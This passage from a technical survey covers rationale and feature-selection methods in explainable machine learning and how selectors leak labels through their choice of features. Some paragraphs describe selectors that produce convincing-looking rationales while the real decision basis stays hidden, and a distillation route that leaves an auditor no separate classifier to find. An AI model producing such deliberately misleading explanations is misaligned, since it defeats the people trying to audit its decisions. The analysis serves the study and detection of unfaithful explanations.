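Results for the same method also vary between research groups. According to *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022), INVASE finds every evidence feature in Syn1 to Syn3 without a false positive, which nearly matches the table. Results for REAL-X differ much more. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) reports an FDR of 41.9% for it on Syn4, against 15% in the table. For L2X on the same dataset, the paper reports a recall of 79.2% and an FDR of 34.7%, much better than the table's 44% and 65%. Both groups were promoting their own methods, and differences in tuning could easily explain gaps this large, so a single published FDR is weak evidence about a selector.

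### A feature that the selector hides

INVASE's FDR is nearly as good as Hide&Seek's, but it loses recall on Syn4 to Syn6 because it often misses the switch $X_{11}$. It selected the switch in only about 51% of the examples, although the switch matters in all of them. If it had always selected the switch, its recall would have been at least 99.8% on all three datasets.

INVASE's predictor receives unselected features as zeros. The selector can therefore select $X_{11}$ only when it is negative, and the predictor can learn that a zero in that place means "positive". This avoids one feature's penalty in half of the examples without reducing accuracy. The recall figures fit this explanation closely. On Syn6, omitting one of five evidence features half of the time lowers recall by 10 points, to the 90% in the table. On Syn5, omitting the switch in the half of examples with three evidence features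 would lower recall by about 17 points, to 83%.

Ellinson and colleagues prove that this is a fault in the training objective, not just in INVASE. Whenever a feature matters only through the range it falls in, hiding it when it falls in one range gives a better score than always showing it. More data doesn't help. INVASE's recall on Syn4 was still 90% after training on a million examples.

The problem can't show up in the FDR, because leaving out a real reason adds no false positive. But with text, the same trick can produce a rationale made up entirely of false positives.

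### One word for "positive", two for "negative"

Zheng and colleagues construct such a case. They start with an ordinary classifier that reads the full text. Their selector picks the first word if this classifier predicts "positive" and the first two words if it predicts "negative". A predictor then learns to recover the label from what it receives. Take two invented reviews:

- *The glass held a gorgeous amber beer* is favourable, and its rationale is "The".
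- *The glass held a hideous brown beer* is unfavourable, and its rationale is "The glass".

The predictor only has to count the selected words, so if the hidden classifier is right 95% of the time, the whole system is too. The words that determined the labels, "gorgeous" and "hideous", appear in neither rationale. Every selected word is a false positive, for an FDR of 100%. The presence of "glass" does give the predictor information, but any other word in its place would have given the same information.

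This is label leakage, in which the selector conveys the label through which tokens it picks rather than through their meaning. The usual objective rewards it. Suppose a rationale chosen for its meaning has four words, the predictor gives the right label a probability of 0.95, and $\lambda$ is 0.02. The objective is then log 0.95 − 0.08 = −0.131. The counting code gives the same probability with an average of 1.5 words, which raises the objective to −0.081.

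Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution under the usual objective selects at most one feature. They also show that leakage can arise unintentionally. They trained L2X to classify images of handwritten digits using a single selected pixel out of 784, and it was 96.0% accurate. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, so the information must have been in its position. A 145-word review has 145 positions to choose from, far more than the two needed to encode two classes.

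### Why the usual checks miss it

Accuracy can't reveal leakage, because the classifier hidden in the selector keeps accuracy high. Sufficiency can't reveal it either if it is measured with the system's own predictor. That predictor receives only the rationale, so removing the rest of the text can't lower its confidence. Training a new network on the selected tokens doesn't help, because, as Jethani and colleagues point out, the new network can learn the selector's code as easily as the old one did.

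A complement predictor would detect that "gorgeous" is missing from the rationale. But Zheng and colleagues show that a selector can pass this check by outputting a full set of relevant words along with the one-word or two-word signal, while the predictor uses only the signal. The extra words make the rationale look better to a reader but don't affect the predictor.

Comparing the rationale with human highlights would expose "The glass", but a selector can hide the code better. It could pick the three most positive words if the hidden classifier predicts "positive" and the three most negative ones otherwise. Most people would find "gorgeous, pleasant, bright" a convincing rationale, even though the hidden classifier might have based its decision on the brewery's name.

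Trained selectors can also be unstable under small changes to the text. Zheng and colleagues trained two selectors on film-review sentences, one with REINFORCE and one with continuous relaxation, and replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Among replacements that left the predicted label unchanged, the rationale changed in 23% of cases with REINFORCE and in 34% with continuous relaxation. For the relaxed selector, about 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one.

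A word that enters the rationale only because "story" was changed to "narrative" is hard to defend as a reason for the label. But the change in the rationale could be harmless when several words in the sentence would each be enough to support the label, and instability doesn't prove leakage. The two models were also fairly weak, with accuracies of 43% and 47% on five classes. Zheng and colleagues asked graduate students to match rationale patterns with the original and altered sentences, and the students got 45 of 80 right, close to guessing.

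### Training the predictor on random subsets

REAL-X removes the predictor's opportunity to learn a code. Jethani and colleagues train it in two stages:

1. Keep each feature with a probability of one half, regardless of its value, and train the predictor on the result. Since the pattern of gaps is random, it contains no information about the label, and the predictor has to use the values that remain.
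2. Freeze the predictor and train the selector to find a small set of features from which it predicts the right label.

Selecting "The" no longer helps the selector, because the predictor has been trained on "The" from both favourable and unfavourable reviews and gives each label a probability near 0.50. Training the predictor first should also prevent interlocking, because the predictor is trained on colour words regardless of which words the selector tends to choose.

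Jethani and colleagues use the same idea to test selectors. They train a separate network, EVAL-X, on random subsets of the input, then use it to classify from any selector's rationales. If a system is 95% accurate with its own predictor but 50% accurate with EVAL-X, its selector encodes the label in its choice of words.

Ellinson and colleagues found that REAL-X selected the switch feature, $X_{11}$, in every example of Syn4 to Syn6. Its predictions were less accurate than those of the other selectors, however, and they suspect that training on random subsets of the features is the cause. A typical training example keeps half of the features, while a good selection is much smaller. With text, the gap would be extreme. If each token of a 200-token review is kept with probability one half, the chance of keeping 20 or fewer is about $10^{-33}$, so the predictor would effectively never be trained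 on an input as short as a rationale. One could keep fewer tokens during training, but most random sets of 20 tokens contain little evidence.

REAL-X also allows the selector to show only the evidence for one label. Suppose a review contains both "gorgeous" and "stale". The selector processes the whole review, so it can pass on only "gorgeous" if it predicts a favourable label, or only "stale" if it predicts an unfavourable one. The predictor interprets either word correctly and assigns a high probability to the matching label. Selecting "gorgeous" would also score well under EVAL-X, since the word really is evidence for a favourable label. In both cases, however, the selector's choice of word has determined the label before the predictor receives any input.

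### A definition of leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues define leakage in a way that covers this case. A selector has no label leakage if, for every selection it can make,

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\; \text{the selector chose } S)$$

The left side is the probability of the label given the words, and the right side is the probability of the label given both the words and the fact that the selector picked them. Suppose "gorgeous" appears in 100 reviews, of which 80 are favourable, so the left side is 0.80. If the selector shows "gorgeous" alone in exactly those 80 reviews and picks other words in the remaining 20, the right side is 1. The selector leaks because its choice adds information about the label. Puli and colleagues make the same comparison in a definition published the same year, which says that an explanation encodes the label when the label still depends on which tokens were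 selected after one accounts for their values.

Oosterhuis and colleagues add a parallel condition, feature leakage, for information about the unselected values. Their example has two independent features that are each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $x_1 = 1$ | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | $x_2 = 1$ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | $x_2 = 0$ | 1 |
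| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

A predictor that knows the scheme is always right, even though knowing one number is not enough to find the sum of two. One can also work out the hidden feature in every row from what the selector shows.

A selector is provably free of both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values selected. This condition is strict enough to exclude a selector that reads the full review and then picks "gorgeous" because nothing else in the review matters.

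To test existing methods, Oosterhuis and colleagues used ten features that are each 0 or 1. With only 1,024 possible inputs, they could calculate the best accuracy that any selector could reach without leakage at each average number of selected features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded this limit, as did TabNet, a network for tabular data that selects features while processing the input. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, which the label's formula makes impossible without leakage. REAL-X's result is the most informative because its predictor trains on inputs with random gaps, so it can't have learned a code from them. One-sided selection is a likely explanation, though the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

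### Selecting without having read the text

Oosterhuis and colleagues also offer a selector that can't leak, called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR). It works like this:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Decide whether to stop, using only the features revealed so far.
3. If the process continues, choose the next feature to reveal, again using only those already revealed.
4. Repeat until the process stops. No revealed feature can be hidden again, and the predictor classifies from all of them.

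A feature that stays hidden never influences a decision, so the selection can't contain information about it. But the selector makes its first choice before seeing any features, so it has to start with the same feature for every input, or draw the first feature from the same distribution. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that any leak-free selector restricted to a single feature has this limitation, provided every combination of feature values can occur.

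A blind start is no great handicap in a table. On Syn4 to Syn6, SUWR learned to reveal the switch first and then the features that the switch made relevant. These are the results of Oosterhuis and colleagues for Syn4, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Recall | FDR | Switch selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 79.2% | 34.7% | 56.5% |
| INVASE | 91% | 10.2% | 56% |
| REAL-X | 99.9% | 41.9% | 100% |
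| SUWR | 98.0% | 20.0% | 100% |

INVASE has the lowest FDR partly because it leaves the switch out of its selections. Among the methods that always select the switch, SUWR has half the FDR of REAL-X, but one in five of the features it selects is still a false positive.

Oosterhuis and colleagues say that SUWR's explanations are guaranteed to be faithful. The proof shows that nothing outside the rationale affected the label, but not that everything inside it did. A revealed feature may turn out to be useless, and because SUWR can't hide it again, it stays in the rationale as a false positive. The selector did consult that feature before deciding where to look next, but this would hardly justify including it for a reader who wants to know which words made a review favourable.

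This weakness could be serious for text. The eleventh column of a table always contains the same kind of information, but the eleventh word of a review can be anything. If "gorgeous" is the thirty-seventh word, a selector that has no access to the review beforehand would have to reveal many irrelevant words to find it. The tests of SUWR used tables and images, where position is meaningful. On small pictures of clothing, SUWR revealed one nine-pixel patch at a time and recognised one pair of trousers from two patches. Choosing one feature at a time also requires running the selector at each step, so long rationales need many runs.

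### Filling the gaps with random values

Hide&Seek keeps the joint training but removes the visible gaps. In place of zeros, it fills unselected features with values drawn at random from other examples:

$$z_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\hat{x}_i$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the random value and $m_i$, between 0 and 1, is the selector's output. The predictor receives $z$ and can't distinguish a hidden $X_{11}$ from a shown one, because both look like ordinary values. Hide&Seek selected the switch in essentially every example. Its FDRs on Syn1 to Syn6 were also low, so avoiding this leak need not increase false positives.

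The rationale consists of the features with $m_i$ above 0.5. A feature with $m_i = 0.4$ is outside the rationale but still passes 40% of its value to the predictor. A selector's basic guarantee therefore holds for Hide&Seek only if the values of $m_i$ end up close to 0 or 1.

The results were weaker on correlated data. Ellinson and colleagues applied the Syn4 to Syn6 label formulas to real records of credit-card customers. Hide&Seek's FDR was 34%, 28% and 39%, compared with 31%, 28% and 31% for INVASE and 35%, 41% and 38% for REAL-X. About a third of the selected features were wrong with every method, although Hide&Seek found more of the relevant features. Bill amounts from consecutive months carry much the same information, so a selector can easily pick the wrong month.

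Text has even stronger dependencies between its parts. A word drawn at random from another review would usually fit its new sentence badly, so a predictor like BERT could learn to recognise replacements, and the gaps would be visible again. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that the proof of no leakage requires replacements that fit the selected features. For text, a language model would have to generate these, which raises the same difficulties as in the statistical tests of Burns and colleagues.

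### Spurious choices and copied rationales

Leakage can begin without a hidden classifier. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) argues that joint training can create a false correlation between a fragment and the label even when the full dataset has none. Suppose every review begins with "The", and an untrained selector happens to pick it more often from favourable reviews. In the fragments that reach the predictor, "The" is then correlated with the favourable label. The predictor learns this correlation, which increases the selector's reward for continuing to pick "The" from favourable reviews, so an uninformative word becomes a stable part of the rationale. The paper proposes searching for fragments that exploit such correlations and training the predictor not to respond to them.

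Some methods train a selector to copy the rationales of an existing one. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026), for example, distils rationales from a teacher model into a student. A good teacher could prevent interlocking, since the student starts with useful targets instead of random choices. But Zheng and colleagues had already argued that distillation could also be used for concealment, by training an ordinary-looking selector to imitate the combination of a hidden classifier and a rule for picking words. The student would have no separate classifier for an auditor to find, and its rationales would contain the same false positives as the teacher's.
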